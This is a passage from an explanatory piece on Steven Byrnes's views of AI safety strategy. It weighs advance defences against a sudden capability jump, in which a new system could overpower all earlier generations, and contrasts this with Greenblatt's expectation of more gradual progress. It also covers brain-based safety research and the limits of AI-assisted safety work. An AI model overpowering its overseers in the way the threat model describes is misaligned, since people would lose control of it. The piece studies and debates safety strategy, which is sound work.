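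Byrnes doubts that advance defences can work if abilities jump within two years. A world with nothing left for a mediocre AI to exploit could still be full of openings for a superintelligent one. He thinks adding one or two intermediate generations of AI wouldn't help, because at least one of the steps would still be large enough for the newest system to overpower everything before it. If Greenblatt is right that progress through the human range will be more gradual, each generation would have longer to strengthen defences against the next. Advance defences are therefore most promising if progress is gradual, which is also when compute rules work best. Unlike those rules, they would still do some good if abilities jumped quickly.

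Byrnes puts most of his hope in safety research done before anyone finds the method, which is the kind of research he does. Researchers have to predict enough about a system that doesn't exist yet to design its motives and safe ways to test it. He thinks the brain makes this possible, because researchers can already study how it learns and how its drives influence what a person wants. If the first human-level system works on quite different principles from the brain, some of that work will be wasted.

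He doesn't expect next-paradigm systems to do the safety research in time. He thinks that by the time they could contribute, turning them into a superintelligence would take only a little more tinkering, while making them safe would still need difficult new ideas. Language models could help sooner, and he welcomes that. But their recent successes in mathematics came on problems whose answers researchers can check, and safety research on an unknown kind of AI has few such problems. Studying the brain's learning algorithm to make a future system safe may also help someone build it.
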